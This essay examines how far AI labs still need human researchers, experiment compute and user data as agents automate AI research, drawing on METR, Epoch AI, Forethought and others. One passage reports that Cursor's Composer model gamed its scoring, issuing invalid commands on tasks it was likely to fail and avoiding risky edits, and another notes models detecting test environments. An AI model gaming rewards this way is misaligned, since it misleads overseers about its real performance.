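Before this review, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's central estimate does not clearly contradict that. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the upper end of the interval, however, AI's contribution would be well above a doubling. The estimates have also been rising, from 1.5 times or more in Anthropic's documentation for one recent model to 1.7 times in its documentation for the next. The blogger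 thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate for the tasks that staff had in mind, the overall pace of research might only double. This would happen if agents made some of the work twelve times as fast but didn't speed up the part that used to take about 45% of the time. That part includes waiting for experiments and work that only people can do.

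### Why the remaining human work can gain value

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* dates from 2024, before agents could do much of AI researchers' work. Some participants' descriptions of their work suggested that agents able to pass certain tests might automate half of their working hours. One participant warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the number of automated hours would suggest. The effect depends on how the tasks that agents take over relate to the ones left to researchers.

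An example with invented numbers shows how automation can make researchers more valuable. Suppose a project takes one person ten days: eight for coding and running experiments, and two for deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. In 100 working days, 100 researchers finish 1,000 projects. If agents take over the coding and experiments, the same staff can finish 5,000. Hiring ten more researchers would then add 500 projects, up from 100 before automation, and losing ten to a rival would reduce the lab's output by the same amount.

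Ten percent more researchers still means ten percent more projects, so the elasticity of projects with respect to researchers is 1 both before and after agents take over four fifths of the work. By that measure, the lab depends on the labour market as much as it did before. The example assumes that every project needs human judgement and that the lab has enough of every other input.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code at Anthropic that human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Code per engineer had risen eightfold by then, but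 The Decoder notes that the real gain in productivity was unclear.

The effect reverses when something other than human judgement becomes scarce. If the lab in the example has enough chips for only 2,000 projects, 40 researchers can direct all of them. The other 60 add nothing, even though no agent can do their work. Real labs face a similar limit on experiments. If one researcher's ideas succeed twice as often as another's, her projects yield as much as his would with twice the chips. A shortage of chips can therefore reduce the number of researchers a lab wants and increase what it would pay for the best of them.

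It reverses more completely once agents can do the remaining two days of work. No lab would then have a reason to pay a person more than it costs to run an agent that does the job equally well. Such an agent might be expensive at first, so pay might not collapse immediately, but it would fall as the cost of running models fell. Agents would not have to match the best researchers if they were cheap and the lab had enough chips to try many ideas instead of choosing carefully among them.

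It is uncertain how soon agents might acquire this judgement, but the NeurIPS test provides some evidence. The agents' AI reviewers identified many of the same flaws as the human graders, and the reviewer built into the test never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a lab could use their verdicts to train agents in the judgement they now lack. However, both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. For now, even at the lab METR examined, AI cannot make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to the co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusion in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

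### Pay and hiring as a test

If labs already needed hired researchers much less, we would expect them to slow hiring while continuing to make progress, offer new recruits less pay, and stop bidding for each other's staff. Losing a senior researcher should also have little effect on their plans.

The available figures, including the rapid growth in lab staff up to 2025, mostly describe the period before agents took over much of the coding. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reasons to make a competitor's offers sound extravagant, but the labs were clearly competing hard for a small group of people.

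There is much less public evidence for 2026. OpenAI's account of its research acceleration covers agents, tokens and experiments, but not hiring or pay. METR saw staffing data at Anthropic, but redactions make its report of little use here. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers have also reportedly left Google over access to compute. Resignations like these are weak evidence of how much a lab needed the people who left. The case that labs still depend on researchers therefore rests mainly on the work researchers do, and much less on their pay.

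Evidence of high pay would not settle the question anyway, because someone who expects full automation can expect pay to stay high until the last tasks are automated. In the example above, if agents cut the human part of a project from two days to half a day, each researcher could direct twenty times as many projects as at the start. Their value to the lab would peak just before agents learned to do the remaining half-day of work, then fall to the cost of running an agent. Large pay packages therefore don't prove that automation has failed. They also aren't evidence that it is about to succeed, since a lab that will always need human judgement would pay just as well.

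Labs may also pay researchers for what they know. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that details of the acceleration could give others a roadmap for going faster. A researcher who moves to a rival takes some of that knowledge with them. A lab might therefore keep paying its staff well, and keep poaching other labs' staff, even after agents make their work much less useful.

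The form of researchers' pay and the proportion of research spending that goes to staff would be more informative than the level of pay. A lab that expected to need few researchers by 2028 would have little reason to promise large stock grants to people who stay until 2030. If salaries keep rising but spending on agents and chips rises much faster, the proportion spent on staff will fall. That would suggest that people contribute less to progress relative to machines, but it would not prove it, because the proportion would also fall if chips became more expensive. Anthropic is preparing to go public, and its published accounts should give outsiders a better view of what it spends on staff.

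Any fall in hiring would probably begin with junior researchers. OpenAI's automated intern does well-defined tasks under someone else's direction, which is also how many people start a research career. A lab could hire far fewer beginners while offering more to people who have shown good judgement. It would then rely on universities and other companies to train the experienced researchers it still wanted.

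## Experiments need compute even when research labour is abundant

A lab that needs fewer recruits still has to test its ideas. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a change to a language model will help, so they train one model with the change and one without, then compare the two. They often repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Agents can write the code for such a test quickly, but running it still takes up chips for hours or weeks.

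### What labs spend experiment compute on

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. It put spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion, including about $500 million for the final runs, and spending on running models for customers at another $1.8 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion of research money paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, synthetic data and other development work. This category is broader than tests of new ideas, and nobody outside the company knows how the money was divided within it.

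The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of every range, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research total.

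*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two Chinese labs that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, over periods between mid-2024 and September 2025. Both labs are far smaller than OpenAI, with research compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million. Experiments probably take up a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total, but there is no newer public estimate of how it divides the money.

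### A formula for labour and compute

How much a lab gains from extra researchers when its chips stay the same depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a production function that economists often use for labour and machinery:

F = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

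- F is research effort, the combined contribution of both inputs.
- E is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI agents supply it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1 − γ). Research effort F produces new improvements at the rate ΔA = θ × A^φ × F^λ, where θ is a constant and φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, written e(ΔA, A) in the model of the two loops. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

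The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) supply a case to work through. Five AI researchers imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company and that every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour. Suppose that E and L both start at 1 and have equal weight (γ = 0.5), that λ is 1, and that L rises to 900 while E stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

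F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 900) ≈ 2

Labour's part of the sum is now close to zero, and compute's part stays at 0.5 however many agents the lab adds. If σ is instead 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 30)², or about 240.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour | Further gain from 10% more experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 10% |
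| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 8% |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit | 5% |
| 2 | 240 times | no limit | 0.3% |

These are the speeds just after the labour arrives, before ideas become harder to find. They also assume that 900 times as many workers never get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5, each speed would shrink to its square root, so 240 would become about 15 and 8 about 3.

For a lab with a fixed stock of chips, the condition for accelerating growth depends on whether σ is below or above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and Whitfill and Wu show that growth can accelerate only if φ is greater than 1. But if φ were that high, a fixed team of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, accelerating growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1.

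Estimates for other industries mostly put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these estimates are too low for AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed. Over longer periods, firms also reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking agents might do this in days.

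Forethought guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which gives a speed-up of 10 to 30 times in the 900-fold case. The guess depends heavily on its author's sense, partly from talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 times is implausible. The complaint that economists have never tested the formula over such a range also applies to values close to 1.

### Two answers from the same data

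Whitfill and Wu made the first direct estimate of σ for AI labs. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a lab that can easily replace people with experiments will use much more compute per employee. They therefore measured how strongly compute per employee rose with the ratio of wages to chip prices. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that labour and compute replace each other easily.

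They then replaced raw compute as an input with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, because as released models grow, a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Computing had become much cheaper, but training runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't use people instead. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

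The data are insufficient to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Both results could be distorted if the true ratio changed, but not if it was constant at some other value. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the version with large experiments, because it implies that the number each lab could run never changed. That version also adjusts for training compute, which Whitfill and Wu had used to calculate research compute, so little variation was left for wages and chip prices to explain.

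The higher estimate also has problems. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should have made no difference, but it changed the result completely. Calculating chip prices another way also lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range where compute sets a ceiling on progress.

### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current and former employees of leading AI companies about a scenario in which AI copies add research labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate regardless of the added labour. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of work waiting for compute.

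| Researcher | Overall progress | Smaller experiments | Better-designed experiments | No bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 5% faster | 15% faster | 30% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | more than from removing bugs | less than from removing bugs | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 10 times | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | "massively" faster | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
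| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 15–20% faster | 10–15% faster | 5% faster |

The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project. Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster. In the formula with equal weights, that range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, so even the most optimistic researcher's answer is compatible with a hard ceiling on the speed-up. That answer would also be compatible with much easier substitution if large numbers of agents duplicated each other's work.

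Researcher 4 expected the next three years of progress to take less than four months, a tenfold speed-up, but thought ten years of progress would come only about three times as fast. That would make sense if agents quickly used up the ideas that existing chips could test. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expected larger speed-ups over longer periods. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress. None had worked with agents like those of 2026.

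### How much compute discoveries have taken

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined individual discoveries rather than the whole research programmes the interviewees had in mind. It listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, and about half on no more than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A quarter needed almost no computation because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed a large cluster for a short test.

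The computation used per algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The original experiments on the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, ran on a machine with eight chips. A 2024 method for training models to predict several tokens at once took nearly 10,000 times as much computation, according to the figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

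Even that method, the most demanding in the catalogue, would cost only about $0.5 million to $2 million at the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. OpenAI's 2024 research budget could have paid for thousands of projects of that size. The gap is less surprising because Barnett's sources were published successes, which left out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method holds up in larger models. A lab has to pay for failures too, because it cannot know beforehand which ideas will succeed.

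His count also gives a small improvement the same weight as the Transformer, and it leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, the researchers had no particular reason to save compute and might have made some of the same discoveries with less. The study is good evidence that a small group with few chips can make useful discoveries, but much weaker evidence about whether a frontier lab could keep up its pace without buying more chips.

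### Ways round the limit

If a lab can predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from runs a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. Small tests also suit automation because much of what they require is people's time to write code. But Whitfill and Wu point out that even a large fixed advantage leaves σ unchanged, so the lab moves faster and then meets the same kind of limit. To keep escaping that limit, agents would have to learn to predict from smaller and smaller runs.

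Past research gives some reason to think this is possible. By Barnett's figure, the compute used in published experiments has grown 2.5-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold yearly growth for notable training runs. Published experiments have therefore shrunk by more than a third each year relative to the largest models. Forethought argues similarly that, across the whole field, training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. That leaves room for fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

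That argument assumes we can separate progress in algorithms from the effects of more compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the two grew together, so some gains attributed to better software may have been possible only with more compute. One of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on the smaller models could therefore have discarded a very useful technique.

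Most of the benefit from research may come from a few exceptional experiments, and a lab that could recognise these in advance would need far fewer chips. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. Others doubt that there is so much to gain, because results are noisy and competent researchers already choose well. Better selection also has a limit. If one experiment in ten now produces something useful, perfect foresight would make each chip ten times as productive, and after that only more chips or tests that use less compute would help.

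Agents do not yet have anything like this foresight. The agents in the NeurIPS test settled on weak approaches even though they had money left. Anthropic's best model often picks better next steps than researchers do, but nobody has reported how much compute those choices save.

Agents can reduce wasted compute by watching experiments around the clock, stopping hopeless ones early and fixing faults that leave chips idle. The interviewees disagreed widely about the value of removing bugs, partly because some counted a badly conceived question as a bug. Large runs lose little time to ordinary coding errors, because labs usually find these in smaller runs first.

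Many such savings also run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code that runs a calculation already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Whitfill and Wu cite a measured example from 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%. Many savings of that size would add up, but agents would have to keep finding them.

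Better training algorithms might be a more lasting way around the compute limit. Each time they become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Forethought considers this a serious objection to the idea of a compute limit, since the number of experiments would then grow along with the number of agents. Whitfill and Wu answer that better algorithms improve the lab's largest models by the same factor, so the number of experiments it can run near that level stays the same. The argument therefore depends on whether experiments have to be near the frontier, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on that question.

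A lab could also concentrate on work that uses few chips, such as writing better instructions for existing models, giving them tools, or adapting them to particular tasks. One interviewee thought that a shortage of talent limited this last kind of work more than a shortage of compute did. Abundant agents would probably help soonest there, although nobody has measured how much a lab could gain from such work if its underlying models stopped improving.

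### What 2026 has added

Nobody has yet measured σ inside a lab. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. They proposed that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to reduce costs. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill had already argued that the debate rests on shaky data and needs experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, models only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiments to future work.

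METR's review of Anthropic implied that AI had sped up progress about 1.7 times, which allows a rough check. If research labour had become four times as productive, as staff reported in March, the formula with equal weights gives a σ of about 0.6. The twelvefold gain reported in October gives about 0.45. Both values are low enough for compute to limit how much progress can speed up. But if the true gain was only twofold, the top of the range in METR's own survey, no value of σ fits, because doubling one of two equally weighted inputs can raise the total by at most half. We would therefore learn more from better productivity figures than from a more elaborate formula.

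### Fewer recruits, more chips

In the worked example, before the agents arrive, a 10% increase in either experiment compute or labour speeds up research by about 5%, whatever the value of σ. With 900 times the labour and a σ of 0.8, 10% more compute adds about 8%, while 10% more labour adds only 1.5%. With a σ of 0.5, the extra labour adds almost nothing and the extra compute adds the full 10%. As the lab's dependence on recruits falls almost to zero, its dependence on chips rises by about as much.

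If σ is 2, experiments stop being the constraint. Another 10% of experiment compute adds only 0.3%, while another 10% of labour adds nearly 10%. By then almost all the labour consists of agents, which also run on chips, so the lab would want to move chips from experiments to agents, and would still benefit from having more chips overall. But better software could keep increasing the number of agents its existing chips support, so research could keep accelerating without new purchases. The strong form of the claim depends on this scenario, and the evidence for it is one of two conflicting estimates from the same 27 observations.

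People who expect rapid automation have generally expected experiments to keep mattering. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading lab with automated research would use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run its AI research agents. The agents' share could grow quickly, however, as it did at OpenAI in the first half of 2026.

A lab that needs more compute for experiments has to buy more chips, rent them, or divert them from serving customers. One of Forethought's interviewees expected an automated company to assign some of its agents to economically valuable work to acquire more compute. Such a lab would still need customers even after replacing its researchers.

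## Whether a lab can generate its own training data or still needs users

Customers supply data as well as money. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data, along with shortages of labour and compute, among the bottlenecks that could stop a lab's models from improving. A lab that kept its best model to itself would have to replace whatever data it now gets from users.

### What a lab learns from users

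When a chatbot gives a poor answer, people often explain what they wanted instead. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages repeated an earlier request and added feedback, such as asking for more detail. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%.

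To use such a correction, a lab can show the model its original answer and the user's complaint, ask for a better answer, and then train the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. This goes wrong when the complaint is harmful or contradicts the user's original request, so Jin and colleagues had another model score the new answers and discarded the bad ones. Their training raised the model's score on a test built from users' requests by 23.4 points, but by only 2.5 points without this filtering.

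Agents leave a different kind of record, because people either keep their work or undo it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on such records. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor puts a version of the model into its product, collects billions of tokens of interactions and converts users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts the model to earn higher scores, checks that the new version does no worse on standard tests, and releases it. Speed matters because training works best when a model learns from data it produced itself.

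In a trial comparing versions of Composer among users, this training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but Cursor made them on top of extensive training in simulated environments, which remains its main method.

The model also found ways to exploit the scoring. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the scoring.

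A lab can learn from usage data where its models fail, even if it never trains on that data. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to turn logs of real coding sessions into tests for other agents, by rebuilding the files and software that the original agent had at the start. In a check on 143 logs chosen from 14,603, 132 could be rebuilt and scored. Human reviewers accepted 38 of the 46 sets of recovered files they examined.

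A lab could keep using such tests after its users left. But people make different requests as models improve, so old logs would become a worse guide to what they want.

### Tasks and users made inside the lab

A lab's main internal substitute for user data is tasks that a computer can grade. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, defines such a task as a written problem, a code repository in a known state and a program that checks the solution. The agent attempts the task several times, and training makes the higher-scoring approaches more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. A lab therefore needs tasks that its current model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. A faulty checking program does more damage than a shortage of tasks, because it rewards wrong solutions.

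Agents can write many of these tasks themselves. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, agents search a code repository for a function, describe what it does and build a task around it, without needing bug reports or other records left by human developers. For work other than coding, Xiaomi builds practice environments from real files and imitation software. Agents explore these and write tasks with rubrics (lists of grading criteria). But Xiaomi also collected real requests from its own employees, to cover the everyday back-and-forth between a programmer and an agent.

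In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment. If it behaves differently there, some of what it learns may not carry over to real work. Jackson and colleagues think the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer.

Some researchers have trained models to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes user simulators trained on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that a later simulator, UserLM-2.0, can produce 100 usable conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations still scored 28.2% higher for naturalness and 8.0% higher for how fully the user covered the intended request.

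Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found that simulated and human users differed in how they gave feedback and how well they noticed false statements, which could affect what a model learns. If a model is trained only with simulated users, errors that people would catch might go uncorrected. Simulators also depend on records of real users, but a lab that already has those records could keep using them after it stopped selling its best model.

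Adding model-written problems to human-written ones can improve training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on those plus 20,000 synthetic ones. The larger set improved a small Llama model, one of Meta's open models, at both coding and mathematics. The experiment doesn't show that synthetic problems can replace real ones, since both training sets included all the real problems. The synthetic problems were also based on solved contest questions or snippets of existing code, which a lab can get without customers.

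Where neither programs nor models can supply the data, labs buy it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars labs spend on doctors and other experts, who write questions and example answers. Other suppliers, such as Mechanize, sell practice environments. An engineer there may spend a week building one to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. Buying data reduces a lab's reliance on users but increases its need for money.

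A lab's own staff can also act as users. Meta now records how its employees use their computers, including mouse clicks and keystrokes, to train agents for office work. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the models "need real examples of how people actually use them". Data from several thousand employees may be more useful for this training than data from a billion customers, because people scrolling through social media don't show a model how to fill in a spreadsheet.

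### What users' corrections added in one experiment

Jin and colleagues tested whether feedback from real users improves training. They trained a small Llama model in four ways. In two, the model rewrote its answers, either with or without seeing what users had said about them. In the other two, a scoring model chose among many answers, either by general quality or by how well they suited a particular user's history. An OpenAI model then compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to real requests. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won and its scores on two standard benchmarks.

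| Training | Real users' requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without user feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Scoring by general quality | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Scoring by the user's history | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Feedback added 5.7 points on real users' requests but about one point or less on the standard benchmarks. Even on real requests, about 70% of the improvement from rewriting came without any feedback. The model seems to have learned mostly what particular people like, which matters much more for a product than for AI research.

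However, all four methods used requests from real users, so the experiment measures the value of users' feedback but not the value of knowing what they ask for. It also used a small model that was already old in 2025. A stronger model might make better use of detailed corrections or need them less often.

A lab's staff may not be an adequate substitute for its customers as a source of training data. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations with 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from just ten. A lab has far more than ten employees, but they are less varied than its customers.

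### What labs' data policies suggest

Labs rarely publish comparisons like this, but their terms of use suggest how much they value the data. Anthropic used to set itself apart from competitors by not training on customers' chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of its free and paid consumer plans to choose whether the company could train on their new chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The company said the data would improve its safeguards and its future models' coding, analysis and reasoning.

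Anthropic gave up a selling point, which suggests it expected a real benefit. But a company with millions of users can collect their data cheaply, so even a small benefit could justify the change.

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub had already trained its coding assistant, Copilot, on Microsoft employees' interactions. GitHub says this brought "meaningful improvements", including more accepted suggestions in several programming languages, but gives no figures. It still wanted data from a more varied group, so on 24 April 2026 it began training on interactions from users on individual plans unless they opted out.

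Both companies exclude their business customers from these changes, and Anthropic also excludes developers who use its API. These customers probably bring some of the most complicated and valuable work, but the companies appear to value their money and trust more than their data. A lab could therefore earn a great deal from businesses while training on very little of what they do, and losing them would reduce its revenue much more than its training data.

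Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor in the largest recent purchase involving usage data, but it is unclear how much the data was worth. Semafor's *SpaceX wins big with Cursor* predicted that the data would make xAI's Grok models much more competitive at coding. According to xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*, the later Grok 4.6 was trained further on data that included anonymised records of work in Cursor. xAI reports a rise from 56 to 61 on an index that combines several benchmarks. That data also included model-written and engineering data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the Cursor records contributed. The purchase price doesn't show the data's value either, because SpaceX was also paying for a product and its subscribers.

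*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, with a separate figure for customer work that later feeds into training. This would help outsiders judge whether a lab still needs users' data. The figure would show how much usage the lab draws on, but not how much that usage improves its models.

### The case that general ability needs real work

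Substitutes for user data are relatively good for coding and chat, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that they fail for most other skills. He expects a lab that automated its research and cut itself off from the economy to produce models that scored ever higher on its own tests but disappointed everyone outside. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people target it.

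He first argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most tasks, labs have plenty of writing about the work but no record of someone doing it. A model can read every biography of an American president without getting any practice at winning an election. Code is different because the text programmers write is the work itself.

One reply is that better algorithms will let models learn more from less data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has this effect and conclude that data will not become a bottleneck. Reed answers that learning more efficiently doesn't help where no relevant data exists.

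He gives two reasons why simulation is not enough. First, without access to the real task, a lab can't tell whether practice in a simulation is improving the skill it cares about. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets reveal knowledge no planner could collect. Whether people will buy a product depends on preferences that become visible only when they choose, so a lab can't simulate those preferences beforehand.

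The SWE-bench example shows that a score can be misleading, but not that a lab learns nothing from it. Coding agents have trained on imperfect tests for years and have become much more useful to programmers. The argument from markets is stronger but covers fewer tasks. It applies to selling a product or running for office, where success depends on other people's choices, but hardly at all to designing a bridge. Reed warns that he makes his claims boldly and "often flippantly", and says his view of the data labs hold is partly a guess.

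Patel reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people become good at their jobs. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that a lab could easily train a model to do this. Patel argues that nobody will build a separate training process for every small task in every workplace, and that people don't need one because they learn as they go. AI models still mostly lack this ability, known as continual learning.

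Patel expects continual learning to drive most of the improvement in AI once models reach human-like ability. Copies of a model would do many different jobs, and the lab would combine what they learned. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", which could happen even if AI systems never rapidly built better successors. A lab with no customers would have few jobs for its models to learn from.

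In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it publicly until June. He argues that, with continual learning, such a delay would give up four months of experience, and a competitor with a slightly worse model could use that time to improve. He also expects labs to offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to refuse their best models to those who don't.

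The number of customers a lab would need is less clear. Patel suggests in his December 2025 essay that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps almost nothing new. If so, a lab might get most of the benefit from a few hundred partner companies in different industries, without selling its best model to everyone.

Patel thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years, while Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic. If an isolated lab solved continual learning first, it could release a model that learned each job within days, and its earlier lack of customers would hardly matter. Reed doubts this could happen, because the lab would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method worked best.

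### How far checkable problems reach

A lab can check much of its AI research without customers, for example by timing a training run. Reed accepts that coding is an exception to his argument and notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

A lab's researchers correct its agents and discard bad work, as customers do, which produces records the lab can train on. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work, so it is unlikely to run short of these records. Because staff use new models before release, the records come from the model the lab wants to improve. If a lab sold an older model and kept its best one for itself, its customers' data would come from the wrong model for this kind of training.

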